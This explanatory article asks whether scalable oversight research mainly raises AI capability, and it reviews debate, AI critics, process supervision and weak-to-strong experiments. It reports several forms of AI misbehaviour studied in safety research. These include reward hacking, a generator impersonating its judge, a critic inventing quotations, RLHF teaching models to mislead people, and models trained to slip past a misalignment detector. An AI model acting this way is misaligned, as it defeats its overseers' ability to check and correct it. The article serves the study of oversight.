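# Is scalable oversight research capabilities research, and does "someone else will do it" justify it?

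## Scalable oversight and the case against it

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into ways to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. Researchers at the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic proposed many of its methods. Since at least January 2023, people in the safety field have asked whether the work makes AI safer or mainly makes it more capable. A common defence is that someone else would do it anyway. To follow the dispute, readers need to know how developers train current AI systems and where that training goes wrong.

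### Training on a judge's scores

A language model first learns to produce text by predicting large amounts of it. Developers then tune the model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Often a second model learns to predict those ratings and supplies most of the scores, because people are slow and expensive. The judge is whoever does the scoring, which can be a person, an AI system or a person with AI help. The model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is mistaken.

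Suppose a company trains a model to summarise rental contracts for tenants, and pays people to compare its summaries. A rater who has read all sixty pages of a lease will mark down a summary that leaves out the clause making the tenant pay for repairs, but a rater with five minutes will miss the omission and pick whichever summary reads better. After enough hurried ratings, the model becomes very good at writing summaries that read well. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well with the judge without doing the task as intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for seeing no mess, and which can earn that reward by shutting off its own vision.

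Capability is what a system can do, and alignment is whether it uses that ability for the purposes people choose. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines both in testable terms. A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest number of good examples, gets it to do the task well. It is misaligned if it is capable of the task but still does it badly when simply asked. The lease model may be both capable and misaligned, because it may be able to write an accurate summary but tend to write a pleasant one instead. On this definition, getting it to write the accurate summary improves its alignment, though the tenant would say it had got better at leases. Much of the dispute over scalable oversight arises because the same improvement can be described in either way.

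More reading time would fix the lease problem, but it would not help with some other tasks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ranked tasks by the kind of supervision people can give. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. In a third kind of task, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find without help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described the far end of this range as "beyond human scale" and gave as examples economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. One could judge an economic policy by watching growth for several years, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. *Trustworthy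 Agentic AI* (2026) points to the opposite problem, AI agents that act faster than a person can review their work.

RLHF relies on the belief that judging is easier than doing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this as an explicit assumption, but only "for many tasks". It notes an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it unless the user also asks for an explanation. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where the assumption fails for an unaided person.

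### The main methods

Most of the proposals help the judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a person decides which offered the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the model then trains on the combined answer. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, trains assistants on tasks that people can judge, then uses them to help people judge the next system, which is harder to judge.

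AI critics are models that comment on other models' work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models whose comments helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did much the same for code. Their critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead the people they were meant to help.

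In weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and test whether the student outperforms its teacher. This does not make the judge any stronger, and sources differ on whether it counts as scalable oversight. OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team, preserved in the forum post *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, used the term only for AI-assisted evaluation and listed generalization separately. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses both under one heading, as later papers generally do, and defines the field as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

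When the criticism appeared, it was unclear how well any of these proposals worked. Jan Leike said in a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that they were still just ideas and that nobody really knew how well they worked. In September 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical, which seems a little harsh. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three sets of experiments, from 2023 and 2024, in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. These experiments tested judging, though, and better judging doesn't establish that a system is safer in use.

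### How the meaning of the term shifted

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" for cases where the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but cannot practically evaluate it often. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside mobile phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle doubtful cases, but the robot cannot ask about every object. The best measure of the whole job might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. During training, the robot has to rely on signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

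"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed semi-supervised reinforcement learning at more length than any other remedy. The system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the researchers grade it on all of them. The paper suggested testing this by having a program learn Atari video games from a handful of direct rewards, relying otherwise on the score displayed on the screen. In all of these cases, a competent judge exists but has too little time.

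By 2022 the emphasis had moved to supervisors who can't competently judge a system's work. Bowman and colleagues wrote of systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", and wanted supervision that would keep working past human level, even when a model deliberately misleads its supervisors. They cited the 2016 paper for this idea. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also credit it with the question of how to supervise systems whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's. But the 2016 paper describes an office robot and a limited budget for inspections.

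The two meanings overlap. If an expert needs a month to check one answer, then for training purposes nobody can check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a definition that covers both, including supervision that is scarce, limited or less capable than the system being supervised. The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* favors something near the original sense. It argues that researchers should expect to be able to judge a few cases themselves, at great expense, and should plan for that more than for understanding nothing at all. It compares this to writing jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, which researchers can do but only slowly.

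In both periods, the people who proposed the methods wrote openly about their link with performance. Amodei and colleagues expected progress on semi-supervised learning to help reinforcement learning quite apart from safety. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for extending training to tasks that people cannot judge, first that machine learning systems could then perform new tasks and second that complex goals could be specified better. According to Bowman and colleagues, scalable oversight techniques aim to improve a model's capability "and, especially, its alignment". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls weak-to-strong generalization attractive for both capability and alignment.

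Two of the 2018 papers set a more modest goal. Irving and colleagues wanted safe methods to stay competitive with unsafe ones, and hoped that debate would produce systems about as strong as those trained without safety measures. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned systems to carry no penalty in cost or performance, so that nobody would have a reason to build the other kind. Both groups wanted a low alignment tax, which is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. A method can have no alignment tax and still add nothing to what AI can do. All of these are also statements of purpose, so they don't show how large the effect on capability has been.

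### The argument in steps

On 25 January 2023 the machine learning researcher David Scott Krueger published "Quick thoughts on 'scalable oversight' / 'super-human feedback' research" on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment. (A David Krueger is also second author of the 2018 paper on reward modelling.) The post, a short list of points, opens with what Krueger took to be the default view in the field. On that view, scalable oversight was the only useful work left on giving AI systems the right training objective, but there was some unease that it might be more like capabilities research, meaning work that mainly widens or improves what AI systems can do. The steps below set out his own view. The second is implicit in the post.

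1. Developers should keep AI to simpler behaviour that people feel competent to judge, either unaided or with conventional tools. There should be broad agreement against building systems for more ambitious roles, such as running a company.
2. Scalable oversight extends training to tasks beyond that limit.
3. For someone who holds the aim in step 1, scalable oversight therefore looks mostly like capabilities research.
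4. A researcher may still be able to justify doing it, on the ground that "If we don't, someone else will."
5. This defence always calls for extreme caution. There are tipping points, levels of participation or refusal at which it suddenly stops applying and one person's choice has a large effect on norms, the shared expectations about what researchers and companies should do.
6. The tipping points lie in different places for different kinds of research and different applications, so the details of each case matter.

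The argument depends mostly on step 1, a view about what people should use AI for. Someone who wants AI to design drugs or run power grids past the point where people can check the work can reject step 1, and then step 3 no longer follows. Step 3 might still be true for other reasons, for example if scalable oversight raised performance a great deal and safety very little in practice. Krueger's version of step 3 does not depend on such a finding, because Krueger classifies the research by the tasks it makes possible.

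The word "mostly" in step 3 is also needed because Krueger allowed that scalable oversight could make AI more reliable on tasks that people can already judge. For example, a developer might have a system assessed by people alone and by people with AI help, and release it only if it was judged safe both times. He also called for training methods that learn more from each human judgement, because he doubted that all the available human labour would be enough to align even simple systems robustly. Developing such methods is very nearly the research problem of 2016. He objects to scalable oversight in the later sense, and his objection doesn't apply to much of the earlier programme.

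Steps 4 to 6 do not depend on the first three. They concern the replaceability argument, a general excuse that doing harmful work adds little harm because someone else would otherwise do it. A researcher could accept that scalable oversight is capabilities research, regret it, and carry on for this reason. Krueger did not rule that out. He held that the excuse fails at certain points, but he did not say in the post where any of them lies for scalable oversight or how a researcher would recognise one. Step 5 is therefore only a warning that such points exist. To use it against a particular project, one would need to know how many others are ready to do the same work and how much their willingness depends on seeing someone else do it first.

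Krueger later added a note saying that a circularity worried him more than the advance in capabilities did, because the case for calling a system safe depends on the safety of the AI assistant that helped to check it. Evidence that scalable oversight adds little to capability would therefore answer step 3 but not his larger worry.

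## How a better judge makes a system more capable

Krueger classified scalable oversight by the tasks it makes possible. It makes them possible through the training that developers do once a model can predict text. In that training, the model learns from its own scored answers, so improving the scoring also changes what the model learns to do.

### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of the loop. The model writes several answers to one question, and a judge scores each one. The training program compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely. The process repeats over many questions.

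Suppose the model from the lease example writes eight summaries of one lease, and three of them mention that the tenant pays for repairs. A judge can push the model towards mentioning such clauses by giving those three a 1 and the rest a 0, which requires recognising a good summary but not writing one. A judge who gives all eight a 1 because they read well teaches the model nothing from that lease, since no summary scores above the average.

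Rad and colleagues showed that when the judge only accepts or rejects each answer, the direction of learning depends on one number, J. J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. Correct answers become more common when J is above zero, the system drifts when J is zero, and wrong answers come to dominate when J is below zero. In their mathematical model, a low but positive J slows learning without lowering the system's final accuracy.

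That result covers random mistakes, many of which training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best average test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when both kinds of random error rose from 5% to 30%. Predictable mistakes are far more dangerous, because the model can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, found that whether the model could learn to cause mistakes mattered more than how often the judge made them. In one arithmetic experiment described in the survey, the scorer wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". After training, the model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with clean scoring.

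### Why judging can be easier than producing

The loop is useful because many tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a large website, which takes a team years to build but which anyone can quickly see is working or not. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) suggests that reasoning tasks are easier to check because the solver has to find a whole chain of deductions that leads to the answer, while a checker only has to confirm that each step follows.

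Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea, the conjecture that P does not equal NP. It says that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. But it concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it gives no reason to expect that checking is easy elsewhere. For instance, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Security is a more practical example, since a careful programmer can stick to constructions she trusts, while someone inspecting a stranger's code has to rule out every possible vulnerability. Leike also conceded in his 2023 talk that it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a given scribble is your signature.

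Checking may also have no advantage over producing answers on factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no such advantage on a standard set of factual questions, and another in which models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them. The paper does not conclude from this that checking has no advantage for facts in general.

An AI assistant can restore the advantage in some of the hard cases. A reviewer may be unable to find the one bad line in a large program, but if an assistant identifies the line and an input that makes it fail, she can usually confirm the bug in minutes. Most scalable oversight methods depend on this second asymmetry, which is that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

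A system can also learn to judge without learning to perform. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for judges whose scores come from a language model's own probabilities. Such a model can reliably score right answers above wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a negligible chance can stay negligible. One of the paper's test problems is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. A good judge's effect on other systems' performance depends on what developers do with its scores.

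### A worked example with two answers

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly with probability p = 0.4. It writes two independent answers and a judge picks one. Both answers are correct with probability 0.16, and then the judge cannot choose badly. Both are wrong with probability 0.36, and then the judge cannot help. In the remaining 0.48 exactly one is correct, and the judge picks it with probability j. The chosen answer is therefore correct with probability

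p² + 2p(1−p)j = 0.16 + 0.48j.

A judge who picks at random (j = 0.5) leaves the figure at 0.40. It rises to 0.496 at j = 0.7 and to 0.592 at j = 0.9. A judge can also do worse than chance if wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones, as when a rater prefers a cheerful but inaccurate summary of a lease to an accurate one. At j = 0.3, the figure falls to 0.304.

Choosing answers this way does not change the model itself, but developers can improve the model by training it to imitate the chosen answers to many questions. If the judge has j = 0.9, 59.2% of those answers are correct, and a model that learned to answer the same way would be right 59.2% of the time with one attempt and no judge. The developers can then repeat the process with the improved model.

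| Judge picks the correct answer (j) | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.219 | 0.151 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.496 | 0.596 | 0.692 |
| 0.9 | 0.592 | 0.785 | 0.920 |

These figures assume that the model absorbs the whole gain each time and that the judge stays equally good as the answers change. The second assumption is doubtful. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If such a judge accepted 90% of correct answers from both, its J would drop from 0.58 to 0.07 and learning would almost stop. Scalable oversight is meant to prevent that drop, and if it succeeds, performance keeps rising for longer.

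The gain from one round is p(1−p)(2j−1). (If the judge accepts or rejects each answer separately, with independent errors, and tosses a coin when the verdicts match, then 2j−1 is exactly J.) The gain is zero when p is zero, since no judge can pick out a correct answer that the model never writes. Rad and colleagues find the same limit in the full training loop, which strengthens reasoning that the model already sometimes produces but cannot start from nothing. For a given judge the gain is largest at p = 0.5, so better judging adds most on tasks that a model gets right about half the time, but where nobody can tell which attempts were right.

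### What each method gives the judge

In a debate, the judge sees both an answer and an argument against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model play both sides on mathematics problems. It wrote a solution as the generator, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, which stayed unchanged throughout, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the generator, it scored 0.75 and the critic scored 0.25. The researchers trained the model on both scores, so it was trained in arguing and mathematics at the same time.

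Debate fails when a side finds it easier to fool the judge than to inform it. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but that limit also leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Instructions to be honest did not help much. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack nearly everything, because it was rewarded only for successful attacks.

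There is also a theoretical case for debate. Irving and colleagues reasoned that, given enough rounds of debate, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that certifying an answer is separate from training a model to find it, and argues that theorists should focus mainly on learning. On that view, the PSPACE result shows how much a judge could check, but not how much capability a developer would gain by training on the judge's verdicts.

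AI critics can help a judge without competing against each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critics that were free to agree, and found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer exchange, at least for judging answers. Critics helped only where they could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and where the judge checked their claims instead of summarising them. The benefit came mainly from rejecting wrong answers. This matters more in training than accepting additional right answers, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

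The weak point is the critic's reliability. In Leike's example, proving that a bug exists may take a complicated test case, which the reviewer then needs another assistant to check. As reviewers add assistants, more of the assistants do work that no person can judge directly. Leike worried that a system might learn to recognise which tasks its supervisors can't check and behave differently on those. He did not know how supervisors would reliably tell when to trust an assistant.

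In process supervision, a judge scores each step of a solution. The judge can be a person or a process reward model, which is an AI that scores single steps. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole proof about once in a thousand attempts. A judge that scores only final answers would give nearly every attempt a zero, and the model cannot learn from identical scores. A judge that scores steps can reward the attempts that got furthest. It can also mark down a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Asking the model for numbered steps is not enough. Kenton and colleagues tried that while still scoring only the final answer, and accuracy peaked lower than without numbered steps.

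But these judges can reward steps that only look good. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model lost 43% of the reward it had gained in training when its responses were reworded. Another process reward model became less accurate as training went on. Human labels can also be wrong, as about a fifth are in PRM800K, a public set of step-by-step judgements. One remedy is to consult the step judge only when every attempt at a problem has failed, which gives the model fewer chances to exploit the judge.

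In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers hope that a strong model trained by a weaker one will learn the task and not the weaker model's mistakes. Suppose a small model labels a thousand contracts as fair or unfair and mislabels a fifth of them at random. No simple rule predicts the errors, and the large model probably learned roughly what makes a contract unfair in its earlier training, so the real distinction is the easiest pattern for it to learn. If instead the small model calls every long contract unfair, the large model can learn that rule just as easily. When the large model does learn the task, training has drawn out an ability it already had, which Bowman and colleagues would count as better alignment.

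On the online forum LessWrong, Ansh argued that researchers should treat strengthening the judge and improving the student's generalization as one research direction. In one scheme that combines the two, a rater reads the model's critiques of its own answers, labels the answers and records how confident she is, and training uses only the confident labels. Ansh also suggested training on subjects, such as cryptography, that people can check but that are as hard as the ones they can't. Ansh was unsure how anyone could gain much confidence in these techniques if the student were deliberately working against its supervisors.

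### Three uses of a judge

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to choose among finished answers as well as to train a system. In the worked example, a judge with j = 0.9 raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.592 before any training, but the system has to write two answers and have them judged every time. With a perfect judge and ten attempts, accuracy would be 0.994. Extra attempts help less with an imperfect judge, because each one may also produce a wrong answer that the judge mistakes for a right one. Both uses raise performance directly, and training removes the need for repeated attempts.

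The third use is to decide whether to deploy a finished model, based on the judge's assessment of it. This decision does not make the model better at its tasks.

*validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows why it matters whether developers train models against a test or only use it to check them afterward. Suppose that only 10% of the models a company might train are aligned, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of a hundred models, nine aligned and nine misaligned would pass. If the company trains models without the test and releases the first that passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If the company instead trains each model to pass, the chance would probably stay near 10%, according to the post, because training would mostly teach misaligned models to avoid detection. The 50% figure follows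 from the stated numbers, but the 10% figure is a judgement about how training behaves.

The real odds could be much worse. If only 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passed would have about a 2% chance of being aligned. Commenters also objected that a company's ideas for alignment may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another gains little. And a company that keeps adjusting its methods until something passes is mildly optimising for the test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, argues that ordinary training already includes many rough measures of alignment, and that it is better to train on some and hold others in reserve.

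A deployment check can still affect capability indirectly. If passing the check persuades a company to release a strong model it would otherwise have held back, people will have more capable AI to use, even though the check didn't improve the model. They will have less if the check stops a release that would otherwise have gone ahead.

### Why less reward hacking often means better performance

In the training loop, a successful hack is usually a wrong answer that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts fewer wrong answers therefore rewards hacking less. The same change raises J, so the model learns correct answers faster. For example, a rater who starts noticing the missing repair clause stops rewarding pleasant but incomplete summaries and teaches the model to write complete ones.

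Kenton and colleagues saw both effects together. Without a critic, their generator learned to insert comments that looked like the judge's own, and its mathematics got worse while its scores rose. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for longer and the generator's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. They guess that the generator kept learning mathematics for longer instead of turning to persuasion, but they did not establish the cause.

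Fixing a judge's mistakes adds little to a system's capability when those mistakes have little to do with skill at the task. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of AI agents in which tighter scoring programs cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged. They also cite a coding study in which faulty tests inflated the training score by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. Repairing those tests would have made the score more accurate without making the model much better at programming.

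Developers can also choose to separate the two effects. They can keep an improved judge out of training and use it only to decide on release. Or they can train with it but stop once the model matches the accuracy of a version trained with the old judge, so that they get less hacking and no extra performance. A rising score from the judge could mean either more skill or more hacking, so developers need an independent measure of accuracy to know when to stop, as does any experiment meant to tell the two effects apart. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics for this reason, since they had an answer key and could keep it out of the debate training. The tasks for which people most want scalable oversight have no such key.

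## What experiments show about performance and safety

Most experiments on scalable oversight measure only how often a judge reaches the right verdict. Others also train a model on the judge's scores and measure how well it does its task. Very few check whether the trained model behaves more safely.

### How much the judge improves

In an early test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer exam questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and questions about long passages that they had little time to read. People could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, and with its help they did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working alone. The experiment measured the accuracy of people's answers, and nobody trained a model on them.

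Debate did less well at first, when short debates about long passages failed to make judges more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, found clear gains when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, included tasks where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics and coding, and found smaller and less consistent gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the advantage with hidden passages shrinks once the judge can read them, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence. Quotation would help less when a judge has the whole proof but can't follow it.

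That paper tested judges that could see everything. A strong model answered one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, the strong model also argued for its answer, and in debate, a critic joined in. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 14.0 points for a pair of Qwen models (7.3 with a simpler prompt), 14.0 for a Gemini pair and 15.7 for a Claude pair. Two other pairs showed no significant change.

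In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted a smaller share of wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. That would raise J, the number that sets the direction of learning in the previous section, by 0.07 to 0.10. But the experiment didn't train any models, so the effect of that increase on a model's performance remains a prediction.

Results for human judges are more recent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half began with a false belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy did not change significantly when a single adviser argued for one of the statements (51.3%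 before, 48.8% after).

The improvement is large, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. In the two-answer example from the previous section, a judge that accurate would raise the model's success rate from 0.40 to only about 0.44. Groups did better, and a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. On related questions, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test had a p-value of 1.0, so it does not support Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carries over.

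AI judges started out far more accurate than the people and gained less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop might be due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not improve significantly either, even with more members. In panels made up of copies of one model, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. The reverse was true in panels of different models. The people gained the most from debate, which is awkward for developers who hope to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones.

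In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied what happens as the gap in strength between the supervisor and the supervised system widens. They used four games, including debate and a game about finding hidden flaws in code, and rated the players' strength on the Elo scale used in chess. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that supervisors in the study succeeded most often at debate for a given gap in strength, but that their success rate fell in every game as the other side grew stronger. These results are evidence about how long supervision might keep working, but they do not measure whether it makes the stronger system more capable.

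### Performance after training on a better judge

The most striking gains in performance come from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write sound proofs, which takes more than a correct final answer. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model attempt proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a checker to list the faults in a proof and predict the score mathematicians would give it.

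This left a loophole. If a proof failed at its fourth step, the checker could report a nonexistent fault in the second step, give the proof a 0 and still earn full reward. The researchers closed the loophole by training a second checker to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and making its rating part of the first checker's reward. The average rating then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the second checker supplied both the reward and the final rating, so the rise may partly reflect the first checker learning what the second one rates highly.

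The researchers trained the proof writer on the checker's scores. About a quarter of its reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own proof, so it received more reward for reporting an error than for claiming success. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder for the checker to judge. The researchers ran the checker many times on each new proof, used the second checker to confirm any faults, and trained the first on the results. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human scoring.

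The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores did not depend on the model's own checker.

The method closely resembles proposals for scalable oversight, with one AI judging another's work and a third AI checking the judge. But Shao and colleagues present it as a way to build more capable mathematical systems, and they tested it on mathematics. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof, which is relevant to safety because a system that reports its own mistakes is easier to supervise. The researchers did not test whether the model also does this outside proofs.

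Clearer instructions can also improve a judge without further training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI judge a checklist for each medical question, with items such as whether an answer recommends a safe dose. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the judge's scores and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

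| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| One overall score from the judge | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written checklist, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |
| AI-written checklist, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The most useful comparison here is between 23.9% and 32.0%, because neither judge had a reference answer. Most of the gain seems to come from splitting one vague judgement into several specific ones. The models that wrote the checklists could also have passed on medical knowledge that the trained model lacked, but checklists from a small seven-billion-parameter model led to almost the same score, 31.9%.

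HealthBench also marks answers against a list of criteria, which probably favours a model trained on checklists. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best checklist method beat a single overall score by only about 7% in relative terms. HealthBench's overall score also combines safety and helpfulness, so it is hard to draw a finding about safety from it. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the checklist items about common serious errors, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the AI had not written very good items of this kind.

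Researchers also use debate purely to improve performance. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes training one model both to solve problems alone and to revise its answers after seeing a debate. The training raised accuracy in both settings, which shows that practice at using other solvers' arguments can make a model better at working alone. A program set the rewards by checking the model's answers against known ones, so the result does not show that debate can supervise a task with no answer key.

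### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that ordinary RLHF made people more likely to approve of a model's answers without making the answers more correct. Scalable oversight is meant to prevent this failure, so it has a safety purpose even if preventing the failure also raises performance.

Checklists do not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied hacking in models trained on medical checklists and found the same patterns, in weaker form, on HealthBench. In its original checklists, 90% of the items rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded leaving something out, giving models a reason to add things. HealthBench was more balanced, at 76% and 23%, which may explain the weaker effect.

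Kenton and colleagues tracked hacking and accuracy throughout training. With a plain AI judge, the model was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

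With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and one trained with a plain judge. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems, so the debate-trained model became clearly better at mathematics than its supervisor, which is the result that advocates of debate hope for and critics worry about.

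The practical benefit of debate is larger than the two-point difference at the peak suggests. A developer without an answer key might keep training long after accuracy had begun to fall, and debate makes that mistake much less harmful.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Debate helped this judge more than it had helped the normal one. Letting the solver respond to the critic raised accuracy further, nearly to the level the normal judge had reached without that response. But the critic also learned to bluff, which measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed. It invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. One model played both parts, so the training that improved its mathematics also rewarded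 it for making things up.

In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, both with debate and with a plain judge, because correct answers usually earned more reward. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model's own settled aim of misleading its supervisors might be much harder to train away than an instruction to answer wrongly.

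A similar debate experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest the results may differ because the Wells experiment used easier problems and limited how long its model could reason. Whatever the cause, a method designed for oversight can improve performance without making the model more honest.

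### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong experiments usually measure how much of a performance gap a strong model, the student, closes when trained on a weak teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher labels 60% of examples correctly, and the strong model gets 80% right when trained on true labels. If the strong model gets 70% right when trained on the teacher's labels, it has closed half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

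*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* showed in 2023 that a strong model can outperform the weak model that labels its training data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. A student model with four billion parameters learned from a teacher with half a billion to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods, including critic training and unsupervised elicitation, which draws labels from the strong model itself. Their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for a total of 800 hours, reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

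In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 for judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 for judging code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, while another had reached 0.97.

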